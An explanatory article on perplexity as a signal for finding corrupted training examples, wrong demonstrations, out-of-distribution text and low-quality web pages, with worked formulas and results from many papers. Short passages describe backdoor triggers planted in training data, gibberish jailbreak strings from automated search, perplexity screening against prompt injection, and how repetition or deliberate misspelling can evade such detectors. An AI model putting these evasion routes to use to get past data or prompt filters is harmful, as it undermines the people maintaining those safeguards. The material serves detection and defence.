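# Perplexity as a signal of corrupted training or prompt examples

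## What perplexity measures and how it is used to flag bad text

Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text. Given the beginning of a text, the model assigns a probability to each possible next piece. Perplexity is high when the pieces that actually follow had low probabilities. Researchers mostly use perplexity to compare models on the same text, where the model with the lowest perplexity predicts best. People who build datasets also use it to compare texts under a single model. They assume that damaged text is harder to predict than clean text, so they look for high perplexity to find examples that have been corrupted, accidentally or deliberately, for instance with garbled characters, an inserted string or a wrong answer.

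Some of these examples are training data, which shape a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts). Others are demonstrations, worked input-output examples in a prompt that show the model a task. In-context learning means doing a task from demonstrations, with no change to the weights. A wrong demonstration can lead the model to a wrong answer.

### From token loss to perplexity

Language models process text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. At each position the model gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and one of those tokens is the one that actually comes next. The token loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that token. A probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, a probability of 1/2 gives 0.69, and a probability of 1/1024 gives 6.93. Perplexity is the exponential of the average token loss. For a text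 of T tokens,

perplexity = exp( −(1/T) × Σ log p(token | earlier tokens) )

where the sum runs over all the tokens in the text.

If a model gives the four tokens of a text the probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, the losses are 0.69, 1.39, 0.69 and 1.39. Their average is 1.04, so the perplexity is exp(1.04), or 2.83. A model choosing among 2.83 equally likely tokens at every step would have the same perplexity. If the last token is then corrupted and the model gives its replacement a probability of only 1/1024, the last loss rises to 6.93, the average to 2.43 and the perplexity to 11.3. The last token's probability is 256 times smaller, but the perplexity is only four times larger. In a longer text, the same bad token would raise the average less.

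The formula divides by T because every extra token lowers the probability of the whole text, so without the division any long text would look suspicious. Arora, Huang and He (2021), in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, also tried the undivided probability as a score and found it highly sensitive to length. Their own formula leaves out the minus sign, which makes their score one over the perplexity, so they flag low values where most other researchers flag high ones. Others skip the exponential and use the average loss directly. Neither of these changes affects how the texts rank from most to least suspicious.

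Hugging Face, which maintains a widely used library of language models, explains in its guide *Perplexity of fixed-length models* that the measure applies to models that predict each token from the ones before it. It is not well defined for models such as BERT, which fill in blanks using the words on both sides. According to the guide, the way a model splits text into tokens also directly affects the result, so perplexities from models with different vocabularies are hard to compare. Perplexity also depends on how much preceding text the model sees. With a large version of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, Hugging Face got a perplexity of 19.44 on a standard test set when it cut the text into separate blocks of 1,024 tokens, and 16.44 when the blocks overlapped so that nearly every token had at least 512 others before it.

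### Turning the score into a detector

A perplexity detector has four steps, and most of the design choices sit in the first and the third.

1. **Choose a scoring model.** This is the language model that computes the perplexity, and it need not be the model that the detector protects. Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, used GPT-2 to screen prompts aimed at much larger chatbots. One can take the scoring model as it comes, train it further on text of the normal kind, or train a new one on nothing else.
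2. **Score each example.** The simplest score is the perplexity of the whole text. Windowed perplexity is a common alternative: the detector computes perplexity on short stretches and keeps the worst one, so that a short burst of nonsense cannot hide in a long and otherwise ordinary text.
3. **Set a threshold on clean data.** The researcher scores a set of examples believed to be clean and picks a cut-off that few of them exceed. With 1,000 clean examples, a cut-off just below the 50th highest score flags 5% of them.
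4. **Act on what exceeds the threshold.** In a training set this usually means dropping the example or passing it to a person for inspection. A chatbot can refuse to answer the prompt.

The third step requires knowing what clean text scores under the same model, since a perplexity of 200 means nothing on its own. In a typical example, the filter in *Reverse Engineering Human Preferences with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) works on windows of ten tokens, with the cut-off set to flag at most 5% of responses from an unattacked model. A single cut-off can also wrongly flag short texts, because tokens late in a sentence are easier to predict than those at its start, and long sentences therefore tend to have a lower average loss. *An Information-Theoretic Approach for Detecting Edits in AI-Generated Text* (2023) therefore compares each sentence only with reference sentences of the same length.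 It does not correct for a sentence's position in its paragraph, although first sentences tend to score higher than later ones.

A cut-off set for one scoring model does not carry over to another either. *Luminol-AIDetect* (2026), which uses perplexity for the related task of detecting machine-written text, replaced its scoring model GPT-Neo with the smaller, more English-centred GPT-2. False alarms became somewhat more common, and the method got worse on non-English text.

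Computation is seldom an obstacle to using perplexity. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), a Google DeepMind report on protecting its Gemini models, notes that a well-built filter might add no computation, because a model has to process a prompt's tokens anyway to answer it. Scoring a training set takes a separate pass over the data, but a small scoring model keeps the computation low.

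### How to tell whether a detector works

A detector can err by flagging a clean example or missing a corrupted one. The false-positive rate is the share of clean examples that it flags, and recall is the share of corrupted examples that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both, so neither number means much without the other. Many papers report the false-positive rate at the threshold where recall reaches 95%.

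Researchers use the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to judge a score without committing to a threshold. The curve plots recall against the false-positive rate as the threshold varies. The area under it is the chance that a random corrupted example scores higher than a random clean one, an interpretation that *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) helped make standard. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, 1 is perfect, and anything below 0.5 means that corrupted examples tend to score lower than clean ones. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) describes how to calculate the AUROC in practice by finding the fraction of corrupted-clean pairs in which the corrupted example scores higher, counting each tie as half. For example, if three clean examples score 10, 20 and 40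 and two corrupted ones score 15 and 60, the corrupted example scores higher in four of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.67.

A detector with a good AUROC can still flag mostly clean examples when corruption is rare, and Hendrycks and Gimpel caution against relying on AUROC when one class far outnumbers the other. Suppose 100 out of 10,000 examples are corrupted, and a detector has a recall of 95% and a false-positive rate of 5%. It flags 95 corrupted examples and 495 clean ones, so about five in six of the flagged examples are clean. Whether discarding them is acceptable depends on how easily one can replace clean data and how much damage a single corrupted example can do.

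### Four kinds of corruption

"Corrupted" covers very different things, and it helps to sort them by where the damage lies.

Garbled text has surface errors, such as typos, scrambled words, and characters mangled by a faulty conversion. Anyone who reads the language can spot them without knowing the subject.

Inserted strings, which are added to an otherwise intact text, include triggers and attack strings. A trigger is a word or phrase that an attacker plants in training data so that the trained model misbehaves whenever it appears. An attack string is added to a prompt to get past a chatbot's refusals. The attack strings that Alon and Kamfonas studied come from an automatic search that swaps tokens until the chatbot complies. They look like gibberish, whereas a trigger can be an ordinary word.

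An answer can also be paired with the wrong question, even when both are flawless on their own. *Noisy Pair Corrector for Dense Retrieval* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from a dataset of programming questions collected automatically from a web forum. The question is how to send a dictionary (a Python data structure) over a network socket, but the code filed as its answer converts a dictionary to text and back without using a network.

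Fluent falsehoods are well written and on topic but wrong. In *On the Noise Robustness of In-Context Learning for Text Generation*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) give an example of how these differ from mismatched answers. A short passage explains that cells form tissues and tissues form organs, and the question asks for the smallest unit of the organ. The right answer is "Cells". They call "Earth" irrelevant noise, a wrong answer that has nothing to do with the question. "Tissues" is relevant noise. It is also wrong, but it is plausible and appears in the passage, so one has to understand the passage to catch it.

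### What has to be true for perplexity to work

Perplexity can separate corrupted examples from clean ones only if three assumptions hold.

The scoring model has to give clean text a high probability. It quite often fails to do so when the text is unlike its training data, so a detector built on a model trained on little code will flag clean code as corrupted. Alon and Kamfonas found raised perplexity in harmless prompts that contained foreign words, mathematical expressions, program code, misspellings or unusual symbols, particularly when the prompts were short. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* also lists web addresses.

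For perplexity to flag corruption, the corruption also has to lower the probability of the text. Perplexity depends on how usual the wording is, which need not match how serious the error is. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) reports GPT-2 perplexities of 136.60 for "This film is good", 237.38 for "This film is bad" and 1044.97 for "This film is goodd". If the reviewer liked the film, the second sentence misstates the review and the third only contains a harmless typo, yet the typo multiplies the perplexity by 7.6 and the reversal by only 1.7.

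Finally, the drop in probability has to exceed the natural variation between clean examples. The three film sentences are easy to compare because they are nearly identical, but real examples vary more. Gao and colleagues point out that a mathematical question with the right answer can have a higher perplexity than an everyday question with a wrong one. The correct film sentence scores 136.60, about eight times the 16.44 that Hugging Face measured on long encyclopaedia articles. The two figures come from different set-ups, so the ratio is only a rough guide, but it suggests that the gap between two pieces of clean text can be as large as the effect of a typing error in a four-word sentence.

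A simple model makes this third assumption more exact. Suppose that the average token losses of clean examples follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and that corruption raises every example's average loss by the same amount δ. The AUROC is then Φ(δ/(σ√2)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If δ is three times σ, the AUROC is 0.98, and a threshold with a 5% false-positive rate catches 91% of the corrupted examples. If δ equals σ, the AUROC is 0.76, and the same threshold catches only 26%. Real losses will not follow the curve exactly, but the ratio of δ to σ is probably still the most useful thing to know about a proposed detector. The ratio can be improved by making corruption affect the average loss more, which raises δ, or by comparing examples that are more alike, which lowers σ.

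Even when all three assumptions hold, perplexity captures only part of the best possible score. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* notes that this score is a likelihood ratio, the probability of the text among corrupted examples divided by its probability among clean ones. Perplexity estimates only the second probability, generally because nobody has a good model of what the corruption will look like.

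### Four uses, and what each one scores

Gao and colleagues propose to find wrong answers among demonstrations by comparing each one's perplexity with that of similar examples. To motivate this, they list four things that researchers already use perplexity to detect: attack prompts, out-of-distribution text (text from a different source or of a different kind than the text taken as normal), hard-to-learn instances and corrupted instances. The works they cite for these uses score rather different objects, so the list does not establish a broad record for a single method.

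For attack prompts they cite Alon and Kamfonas, who score the entire prompt, including both the request and the attack string. For out-of-distribution text they cite two works. Arora, Huang and He score the whole input with a GPT-2 further trained on normal data. Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Level Knowledge Distillation for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Text*, also average the token loss over the whole text, but they use a new model trained only on normal examples because they worry that a model with broad earlier training may already have been trained on text like the "abnormal" examples, which would make those examples easy to predict.

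The entry for hard-to-learn instances fits less well. In *Demystifying Prompts in Language Models via Perplexity Estimation* (2022), Gonen, Iyer and colleagues compare different wordings of the same instruction, rather than scoring individual examples to find the difficult ones. For each wording, they compute the perplexity of the prompt with the input included, average it over 1,000 inputs, and prefer the wordings with the lowest average. The prompt leaves out the answer, so a wrong answer could not affect this score.

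For corrupted instances the citation is to Zhang and colleagues, and their "perplexity" does not come from a language model's token predictions at all. They train a retriever, a system that finds documents for a query by measuring how similar the two are. Their score for a query q and its recorded document d is

−log [ exp(τ·f(q,d)) / ( exp(τ·f(q,d)) + Σ exp(τ·f(q,dⱼ)) ) ]

where f is the similarity, τ is a scaling constant and the dⱼ are documents drawn at random. The score is high when the recorded document suits the query little better than a random one does. They also manage without a clean set for the threshold: they fit two overlapping bell curves to the scores of all the training pairs and treat a pair as noise unless it more probably belongs to the lower curve. This may be a sensible way to find mismatched pairs, but it is little evidence about token loss. None of the five works uses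 a language model to score an answer together with its question in order to find out whether the answer is wrong, which is what Gao and colleagues set out to do.

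## Detecting text from an unfamiliar source

Text from the wrong source can get into a dataset when, for example, a program that collects news articles also picks up forum posts. Detecting such text differs from detecting corruption, since a forum post may be uncorrupted. But the experiments show fairly clearly which differences between texts raise perplexity and which lower it, and a detector of corrupted text also depends on these effects.

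A language model should give low probability to text unlike its training data. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) checked this with OLMo, a language model whose training corpus is public. OLMo's perplexity on a statement closely tracked how often the statement's short word sequences occur in that corpus.

### Perplexity and classifier confidence

To detect unfamiliar text by perplexity, one usually uses a scoring model trained further on normal examples. The main alternative, which Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed as a baseline in 2016, needs labelled examples. If the normal texts are film reviews labelled "positive" or "negative", one trains a classifier to predict the label and scores a new text by the higher of the two label probabilities. A review that gets 0.99 for "positive" counts as normal, while a text that gets only 0.55 may come from an unfamiliar source.

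These scores respond to different parts of a text. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (Arora, Huang and He) divides a text's features into semantic ones, which vary with the label, and background ones, which do not. In a film review, "best" and "beautifully" are semantic and "movie" is background. Moving from film reviews to book reviews is a background shift, because the words of praise stay much the same while "book" replaces "movie". A semantic shift brings in new classes, as when a passenger asks a flight-booking system for a meal voucher.

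Write b for the background features, s for the semantic features and y for the label, and assume that b and s are independent. A language model estimates

p(x) = p(s) × p(b)

and an unusual value of either part lowers the result. A classifier estimates

p(y | x) ∝ p(s | y) × p(b | y) × p(y) ∝ p(s | y) × p(y)

where p(b | y) drops out because it is the same for every label. An ideal classifier's confidence therefore does not depend on the background at all, and cannot reveal a pure background shift. Perplexity can, but its wider sensitivity has a cost. If only the semantic part has changed, the ordinary variation in background between one normal text and the next is just noise.

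### Results on fourteen pairs of datasets

To test this on real text, Arora, Huang and He trained the smallest GPT-2 (117 million parameters) further on each normal dataset for the perplexity score, and a RoBERTa classifier of about the same size for the confidence score. Of their 14 pairs of datasets, 12 have mainly a background shift. Six of these use reviews, and the other six use natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) implies another (the hypothesis). The remaining two pairs have a semantic shift: some classes of a dataset serve as normal text and the rest as foreign. A selection of the AUROCs:

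| Normal text | Foreign text | Shift | Perplexity | Classifier confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentences from film reviews) | IMDB (full film reviews) | Background | 0.979 | 0.662 |
| IMDB | Yelp (reviews of businesses) | Background | 0.779 | 0.671 |
| SNLI (inference) | MNLI (inference, other genres) | Background | 0.967 | 0.756 |
| MNLI | RTE (inference, another domain) | Background | 0.680 | 0.765 |
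| Five news topics | 36 other news topics | Semantic | 0.602 | 0.789 |
| Four classes of Wikipedia text | Ten other classes | Semantic | 0.754 | 0.888 |

Perplexity did better on 11 of the 12 background pairs (all but MNLI against RTE) and worse on both semantic pairs. This fits the derivation quite well.

However, these AUROCs make the detector look more useful than it is. To catch 95% of the IMDB reviews mixed in with SST-2 sentences, the perplexity detector has to flag 8.6% of the SST-2 sentences too. To catch 95% of the Yelp reviews mixed in with IMDB reviews, it has to flag 70.2% of the IMDB reviews, and for the news topics it has to flag 88.5% of the normal texts. The detector could serve as an automatic filter only in the first case, which is probably the easiest because SST-2 and IMDB differ in length as well as in source.

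Genres within MNLI make a more even comparison. The perplexity AUROC ranged from 0.606, for detecting fiction among articles from the magazine *Slate*, to 0.927, for detecting telephone conversations among travel writing. Classifier confidence stayed close to chance throughout. *Slate* articles were much easier to detect among fiction (0.816) than fiction was among *Slate* articles, perhaps because a general magazine is so varied that little looks unusual beside it.

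A high score is also a poor guide to whether unfamiliar text will reduce a classifier's accuracy. Perplexity separated SST-2 from Yelp almost perfectly (0.987), yet the SST-2 classifier was 93.8% accurate on SST-2 and 94.4% on Yelp. Perplexity separated SNLI from RTE nearly as well (0.946), but the classifier's accuracy fell from 90.1% on SNLI to 67.5% on RTE. Arora, Huang and He suggest that when the shift is mostly in the background, it may be better to adapt the model to the new text than to detect it. Someone who cleans a dataset by filtering on whole-text perplexity may therefore throw out a good deal of useful material.

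These models are small by current standards, and the ranking of the two methods partly depends on model size. With a 355-million-parameter RoBERTa, classifier confidence nearly matched perplexity at distinguishing IMDB from Yelp reviews, possibly because the larger classifier also learned some background features. Larger models made little difference on the news topics.

### Why repetitive text scores as normal

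The same experiments included eight challenge sets, which researchers had built to expose weaknesses in classifiers. For one, annotators edited IMDB reviews as little as possible to reverse their sentiment. The other seven contain natural language inference examples, which Arora, Huang and He compared with normal text from MNLI.

| Challenge set | What is unusual about it | Perplexity | Classifier confidence |
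|---|---|---|---|
| HANS | Sentence pairs from fixed templates | 0.983 | 0.550 |
| Edited reviews | Smallest edit that reverses the verdict | 0.535 | 0.637 |
| Negation | "and false is not true" added to the hypothesis | 0.445 | 0.605 |
| Spelling errors | Misspelling in one word of the premise | 0.439 | 0.577 |
| Word overlap | "and true is true" added to the hypothesis | 0.424 | 0.617 |
| Numerical reasoning | Sentence pairs about quantities | 0.275 | 0.758 |
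| Length mismatch | "and true is true" added five times to the premise | 0.196 | 0.516 |
| Antonyms | Hypothesis repeats the premise with an antonym | 0.045 | 0.553 |

Perplexity detects only the templates here. It performs close to chance on the edited reviews, which is unsurprising when a fluent edit changes a few words in a paragraph. The last six rows are all below 0.5, so the altered examples tended to have lower perplexity than the real ones.

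Repetition explains the worst of these. Once a phrase has occurred, a language model gives its next occurrence a much higher probability. To illustrate with invented losses, suppose a premise has 20 tokens with an average loss of 4, for a perplexity of 54.6. Adding "and true is true" once contributes four tokens with an average loss of 3.5, and the perplexity falls slightly to 50.2. If four more copies follow, with an average loss of 0.3 per token, the perplexity falls to 11.8. The table shows the same pattern, where one copy gives 0.424 and five copies give 0.196.

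Overlap between premise and hypothesis has the same effect. If the premise is "The soup was hot when it reached the table" and the hypothesis is identical except for "cold", the eight copied words are easy to predict and have very low losses, while "cold" has a high one. Arora, Huang and He point out that an attacker could use repetition to get past such a detector.

The spelling result is harder to explain. A misspelling should raise the loss of the tokens around it, which on its own should push the AUROC slightly above 0.5. The misspelt examples presumably differ from the comparison set in some other way that lowers their perplexity, and one misspelt word per example was too little to offset that effect.

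A detector that has already seen some of each challenge set can easily recognise the rest, except for the edited reviews. Logistic regression on word counts, trained on part of each set, reached 0.984 on the spelling errors, 0.973 on the antonyms and 1.000 on the length mismatches, but only 0.775 on the edited reviews. Reversing the perplexity score would also give 0.955 on the antonyms, but this would require knowing in advance that the unfamiliar text would be repetitive.

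### The same failure in images

*Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) had already reported this reversal in image models. A model trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of things like dogs, horses and trucks, had a lower loss on photographs of house numbers from a set called SVHN than on new CIFAR-10 images. The average loss was 2.389 bits per dimension on the house numbers and 3.464 on the CIFAR-10 images, where a dimension is one colour value of one pixel. Each image has 3,072 of these values, so the total loss on a house number was about 3,300 bits lower on average, although the model had never seen one in training. A model trained on pictures of clothing likewise assigned higher probability to handwritten digits than to clothing.

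The same failure occurred in a different architecture, PixelCNN, which predicts each pixel from the earlier ones much as a language model predicts tokens. It did not occur in reverse, since a model trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihood to CIFAR-10 images. *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) describes the failure as most likely when the foreign data are in some sense simpler than the training data. Repetitive text seems a fair analogue of such simpler data.

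In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) argued that we should not expect normal data where probability is highest. For example, if a coin lands heads 90% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, with a perplexity of 1.11. That sequence will almost never occur, because a typical one has about ten tails and a perplexity of 1.38. They proposed testing whether an input's likelihood is close to the usual values for normal data, and flagging it if the likelihood is too high or too low. The test worked on several of the image pairs that had caused trouble before.

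For text, this amounts to adding a lower threshold on perplexity. It would probably catch many of the antonym and length-mismatch examples, but it would also flag clean, formulaic text such as legal notices. It would miss most of the spelling errors and edited reviews, whose scores lie in the middle of the normal range. It may also help detect machine-written text. According to *Detecting the Machine* (2026), models of the GPT-2 and GPT-Neo families systematically assign such text a lower perplexity than human writing, so chatbot answers in a collection of human ones can easily pass a detector that flags only high scores.

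### Subtracting a background model

Another remedy is to compare a text's probability under the model with its probability under a more general model. Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019) developed this method for DNA in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*. When they used a model's likelihood alone to detect sequences from bacteria missing from the training data, the AUROC was only 0.626. The likelihood depended heavily on the share of the letters G and C in a sequence, which can be similar in unrelated bacteria. In the clothing images, it depended heavily on the number of blank pixels.

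Their method trains two models of the same design:

1. Train one model on the normal data.
2. Make a damaged copy of the data by replacing each letter or pixel value, with a probability of roughly 10 to 20%, by a random other one. This destroys specific patterns but leaves the overall statistics mostly intact.
3. Train a background model on the damaged copy.
4. Score a new input x by log p(x) − log p₀(x), where p is the normal model and p₀ the background model. A low score suggests that x is foreign.

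The likelihood ratio between the two models cancels out whatever both predict equally well. Suppose normal text has an average loss of 3 per token under the normal model and 4.5 under the background model, while some repetitive text has a loss of 1 under both. Perplexity under the normal model ranks the repetitive text as more normal. The log-likelihood ratio is 1.5 per token for the normal text and 0 for the repetitive text, so it correctly flags the repetitive text.

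With this correction, the AUROC rose from 0.089 to 0.994 for digits among clothing, from 0.095 to 0.930 for house numbers among CIFAR-10 photographs, and from 0.626 to 0.755 for bacteria. The improvement was much smaller for bacteria, the task closest to a real application. The method also needs some foreign data, real or simulated, to choose the replacement rate.

Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, give a more basic reason for preferring ratios. They show that even a perfectly trained model would not solve the problem seen in the house-number result, because for continuous data a probability density depends on how one describes the data. Take squares whose sides are spread evenly between 0 and 1 metre. Described by side, every square has the same density. Described by area, a square with a side of 0.1 metres has nine times the density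 of one with a side of 0.9 metres, so a density threshold could flag the large squares as anomalies even though the squares themselves are the same. Le Lan and Dinh prove that, under mild conditions, one can always find a reversible redescription that gives the data points any chosen densities, including densities that rank the anomalies highest.

They acknowledge that the proof does not carry over directly to text, which is discrete, but they see a counterpart in arbitrary choices such as how to split text into tokens. This choice particularly affects perplexity because perplexity averages over tokens. If a sentence has a total loss of 12, its perplexity is 20.1 when the model splits it into four tokens and 7.4 when it splits it into six.

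A ratio of two densities avoids the original problem, since a redescription multiplies both by the same factor. In return, one has to say what the anomalies are likely to look like. Le Lan and Dinh note that a plain density score makes such a guess too, namely that anomalies are spread uniformly. For text, this would mean tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of V tokens. The log of the ratio between that distribution and the model's, divided by the number of tokens, is

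average token loss − log V

and as log V is a constant, this ranks texts of equal length exactly as perplexity does. Perplexity is thus the ideal score if the corrupted examples are random strings of tokens, and there is no reason to expect it to be ideal for anything else.

### Better scoring models and larger ones

For text, a general language model is the obvious background model. *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) divides the probability of a text under the original model by its probability under the same model after further training on normal text. The paper uses Llama 2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters and Mistral with 7 billion, all far larger than the GPT-2 of the earlier tests.

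Their most dramatic result is hardly evidence against perplexity. With posts from online newsgroups as normal text and SST-2 sentences as foreign, the likelihood from the further-trained 7-billion-parameter Llama had an AUROC of 0.008, and the ratio had 1.000. Their likelihood is the probability of the whole text, without division by its length, and they attribute the failure to the newsgroup posts being much longer. Arora, Huang and He also got an AUROC near 0 when they left out the division with IMDB as normal text, whereas perplexity gave 0.969.

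Short requests to digital assistants are a fairer test because length probably matters less. On three such datasets, the ratio raised the 7-billion-parameter model's AUROC from 0.960 to 0.994, from 0.912 to 0.993 and from 0.821 to 0.917. On the third dataset, which was the hardest, the 13-billion-parameter model did no better than the smaller one (0.820 without the ratio and 0.915 with it).

Training a small model differently can also help. Wu and colleagues train their scoring model only on normal text, so it has had no exposure to foreign text. On its own, such a model would lack what pretraining teaches about meaning, so they use knowledge distillation. A pretrained GPT-2, trained further on the normal text, acts as a teacher, and a new model learns to reproduce its predictions and internal representations on normal text only. With film-review sentences as normal text, perplexity gave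 an AUROC of 0.927 with the further-trained GPT-2, 0.966 with the model trained from scratch, and 0.980 with the distilled model. The method did less well on news articles, probably because their lengths vary more and perplexity fluctuates with length.

Some of the strongest detectors use embeddings, the lists of numbers a model uses to represent a text internally, instead of perplexity. They flag texts whose embeddings are far from those of normal texts. Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2023) tested this in *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?* with LLaMA models of 7 to 65 billion parameters. Without further training, the AUROC was at least 0.990 at every size when the foreign text came from a different dataset. For new classes within a single domain, it ranged from 0.887 to 0.976, and the largest model did best. The study did not test perplexity on the same data.

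Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, trained a model to summarise BBC articles and tested whether the perplexity of its summaries could identify documents from other sources. Perplexity gave an AUROC of 0.909 for informal stories from Reddit but 0.424 for articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. An embedding distance with a background distance subtracted gave 0.998 and 0.958. For CNN articles, the model often produced the stock sentence "All images are copyrighted", and a memorised sentence like this may well have a low perplexity. Because the study scored the summaries, it is little evidence of how well the perplexity of the articles themselves would work.

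Subtracting a background can also remove useful signal. *Amplifying, Not Learning* (2026) found that raw perplexity, used to detect machine-written text, wrongly singled out informal human writing with an AUROC of 0.78. Correcting for the background with a ratio lowered this to 0.51, close to chance, but the detector then generalised less well to text from other generators.

Spam detection shows a similar trade-off, and spam is closer to corrupted text. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues trained their models further on legitimate messages only and used the ratio to find spam. On the Enron collection of emails, the ratio raised the 7-billion-parameter model's AUROC from 0.721 to 0.991. On text messages, the raw likelihood did better than the ratio (0.960 against 0.866), and the gap was wider with the 13-billion-parameter model (0.957 against 0.810). They attribute this to spammers misspelling words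 on purpose to evade filters. The general model also gives such text a low probability, so dividing by that probability cancels much of the evidence.

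## Filtering web text before training

In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, a language model learns to predict text from a very large corpus. Most of the corpus usually comes from the web, and much of it is keyword lists, advertisements, navigation menus and badly converted pages. Nobody has labelled these pages as good or bad, so researchers cannot calculate a filter's recall or AUROC. Instead, they train one model on the filtered text and another on the unfiltered text, and see which does better. This shows whether the filter kept useful text, which is somewhat different from whether it found the damaged pages.

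### Comparing a target model with a general one

An early method came from machine translation, where developers often have a little text from the domain they need and a large pool of text from everywhere else. Moore and Lewis (2010), in *Intelligent Selection of Language Model Training Data*, train one language model on the domain's text and another on the pool, and score each sentence s of the pool by

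H_in(s) − H_pool(s)

where H is the cross-entropy, another name for the average token loss, under the in-domain model and the pool model. They keep the sentences with the lowest scores.

This is the log-likelihood ratio from the previous section with its sign reversed, and it appeared nine years before Ren and colleagues applied the idea to DNA. Stock phrases such as "Thank you for your help" are easy to predict in any domain, and the ratio keeps them from displacing sentences typical of the target domain.

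Moore and Lewis selected text by cross-entropy difference and got better language models from less data than with random selection or in-domain perplexity alone. *Data Selection with Fewer Words* (Axelrod, 2015) describes an extension of the method to pairs of sentences in two languages. Training on the most relevant 1 to 20% of the data gave translation systems that were smaller, needed fewer resources and were often better. *Cynical Selection of Language Model Training Data* (2017) still treats cross-entropy difference as the standard method to improve on.

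### Scoring pages by their likeness to Wikipedia

A general-purpose model has no single target domain. Wenzek, Lachaux and colleagues (2019), in *CCNet*, used Wikipedia as a stand-in for good writing. Their pipeline processes Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, in four steps:

1. Remove duplicated paragraphs. These made up 70% of the text, and many were menus or cookie warnings.
2. Identify the language of each page, and discard the page if the language is unclear.
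3. Score the page by its perplexity under a model trained on Wikipedia in the same language. The scoring models, which cover 48 languages, are 5-gram models. They predict each token from the four before it using counts, which is far cheaper than running a neural network.
4. Split each language's pages into three equal bands: the head (lowest perplexity), the middle and the tail.

Because the bands are equal in size, each language has its own thresholds. Perplexity varied much more in some languages than in others, which Wenzek and colleagues attribute to the size of each language's Wikipedia rather than the quality of the pages.

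The bands were checked by training word embeddings on each one and testing the embeddings on analogies. English embeddings scored 77.9 when trained on the head, 74.2 on the middle and 62.0 on the tail. Polish embeddings scored 65.3, 62.8 and 59.9, respectively.

Journalism and other well-written pages ended up in the low-perplexity head, and some long keyword lists ended up in the high-perplexity tail. But the tail also contained valid text whose vocabulary differs from Wikipedia's, such as conversational blog comments and specialist forums full of jargon. Wenzek and colleagues therefore didn't delete any text based on its perplexity.

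### Which band to keep

Marion, Wang and colleagues (2023) found in *When Less is More* that keeping the text with the lowest perplexity was the worst choice, although CCNet's results suggest doing so. They started from 7.6 billion tokens of Common Crawl that had already passed rule-based filters, and scored the text's perplexity with models of 124 million to 52 billion parameters. They then kept the lowest, middle or highest 10, 30, 50 or 70% and trained a new 124-million-parameter model on each selection.

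The middle band did best. With the 52-billion-parameter scoring model, keeping the middle 50% lowered the new model's perplexity on held-out web text by 0.97% compared with training on everything, and keeping the middle 30% lowered it by 0.80%. These gains are small, but the second came from training on less than a third of the text.

The choice of scoring model mattered about as much as filtering itself. The best result with the 52-billion-parameter model was 2.2% better than the best with a 124-million-parameter one. Among small scoring models, one trained on Wikipedia beat one trained on Common Crawl by 0.69%.

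The benefit is less clear on classification tasks. After further training on SST-2, the film-review task, models pretrained on the middle band were 77.3 to 78.4% accurate, depending on the share of text kept, compared with 78.2% for the model pretrained on everything. On QNLI, which turns question answering into a yes-or-no decision, the middle-band models were 65.9 to 66.7% accurate, compared with 65.4% for the model pretrained on everything.

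Ankner, Blakeney and colleagues (2024), in *Perplexed by Perplexity*, used 33 question-answering tasks instead of perplexity on held-out text. They trained a 125-million-parameter scoring model on a random part of a corpus, scored the rest with it, and kept half. They then trained a model of 1 billion parameters on what was left. They report accuracy above chance, so a model that gets 40% right on questions with four options scores (40 − 25)/(100 − 25), or 20%. The averages were:

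| Text kept | The Pile | Dolma |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 13.73 | 13.84 |
| Half with the lowest perplexity | 9.56 | 12.96 |
| Middle half | 13.50 | 15.35 |
| Half with the highest perplexity | 15.62 | 14.52 |

The half with the lowest perplexity was again the worst. But on the Pile, the half with the highest perplexity was best. The middle half, which was best on Dolma, did slightly worse on the Pile than no filtering. The best selections also helped models with 3 billion parameters, raising the average score from 18.63 to 20.67 on the Pile and from 19.20 to 19.79 on Dolma.

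Ankner and colleagues offer no theory that would predict the best perplexity band for a new corpus, but the make-up of their two corpora may explain why the best band differed. The Pile combines 22 sources, many of them curated, and only 15.6% of it comes from general web scrapes, while Dolma is 81.3% Common Crawl. High perplexity may therefore more often indicate demanding text in the Pile and garbage in Dolma.

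Their results also cast doubt on held-out perplexity as a measure of a filter's success. Training on the high-perplexity half of the Pile worsened perplexity on held-out Pile text from 7.83 to 8.51, even though task scores rose. A filter changes the mix of text the model learns from, so the model may well predict the original mix less accurately.

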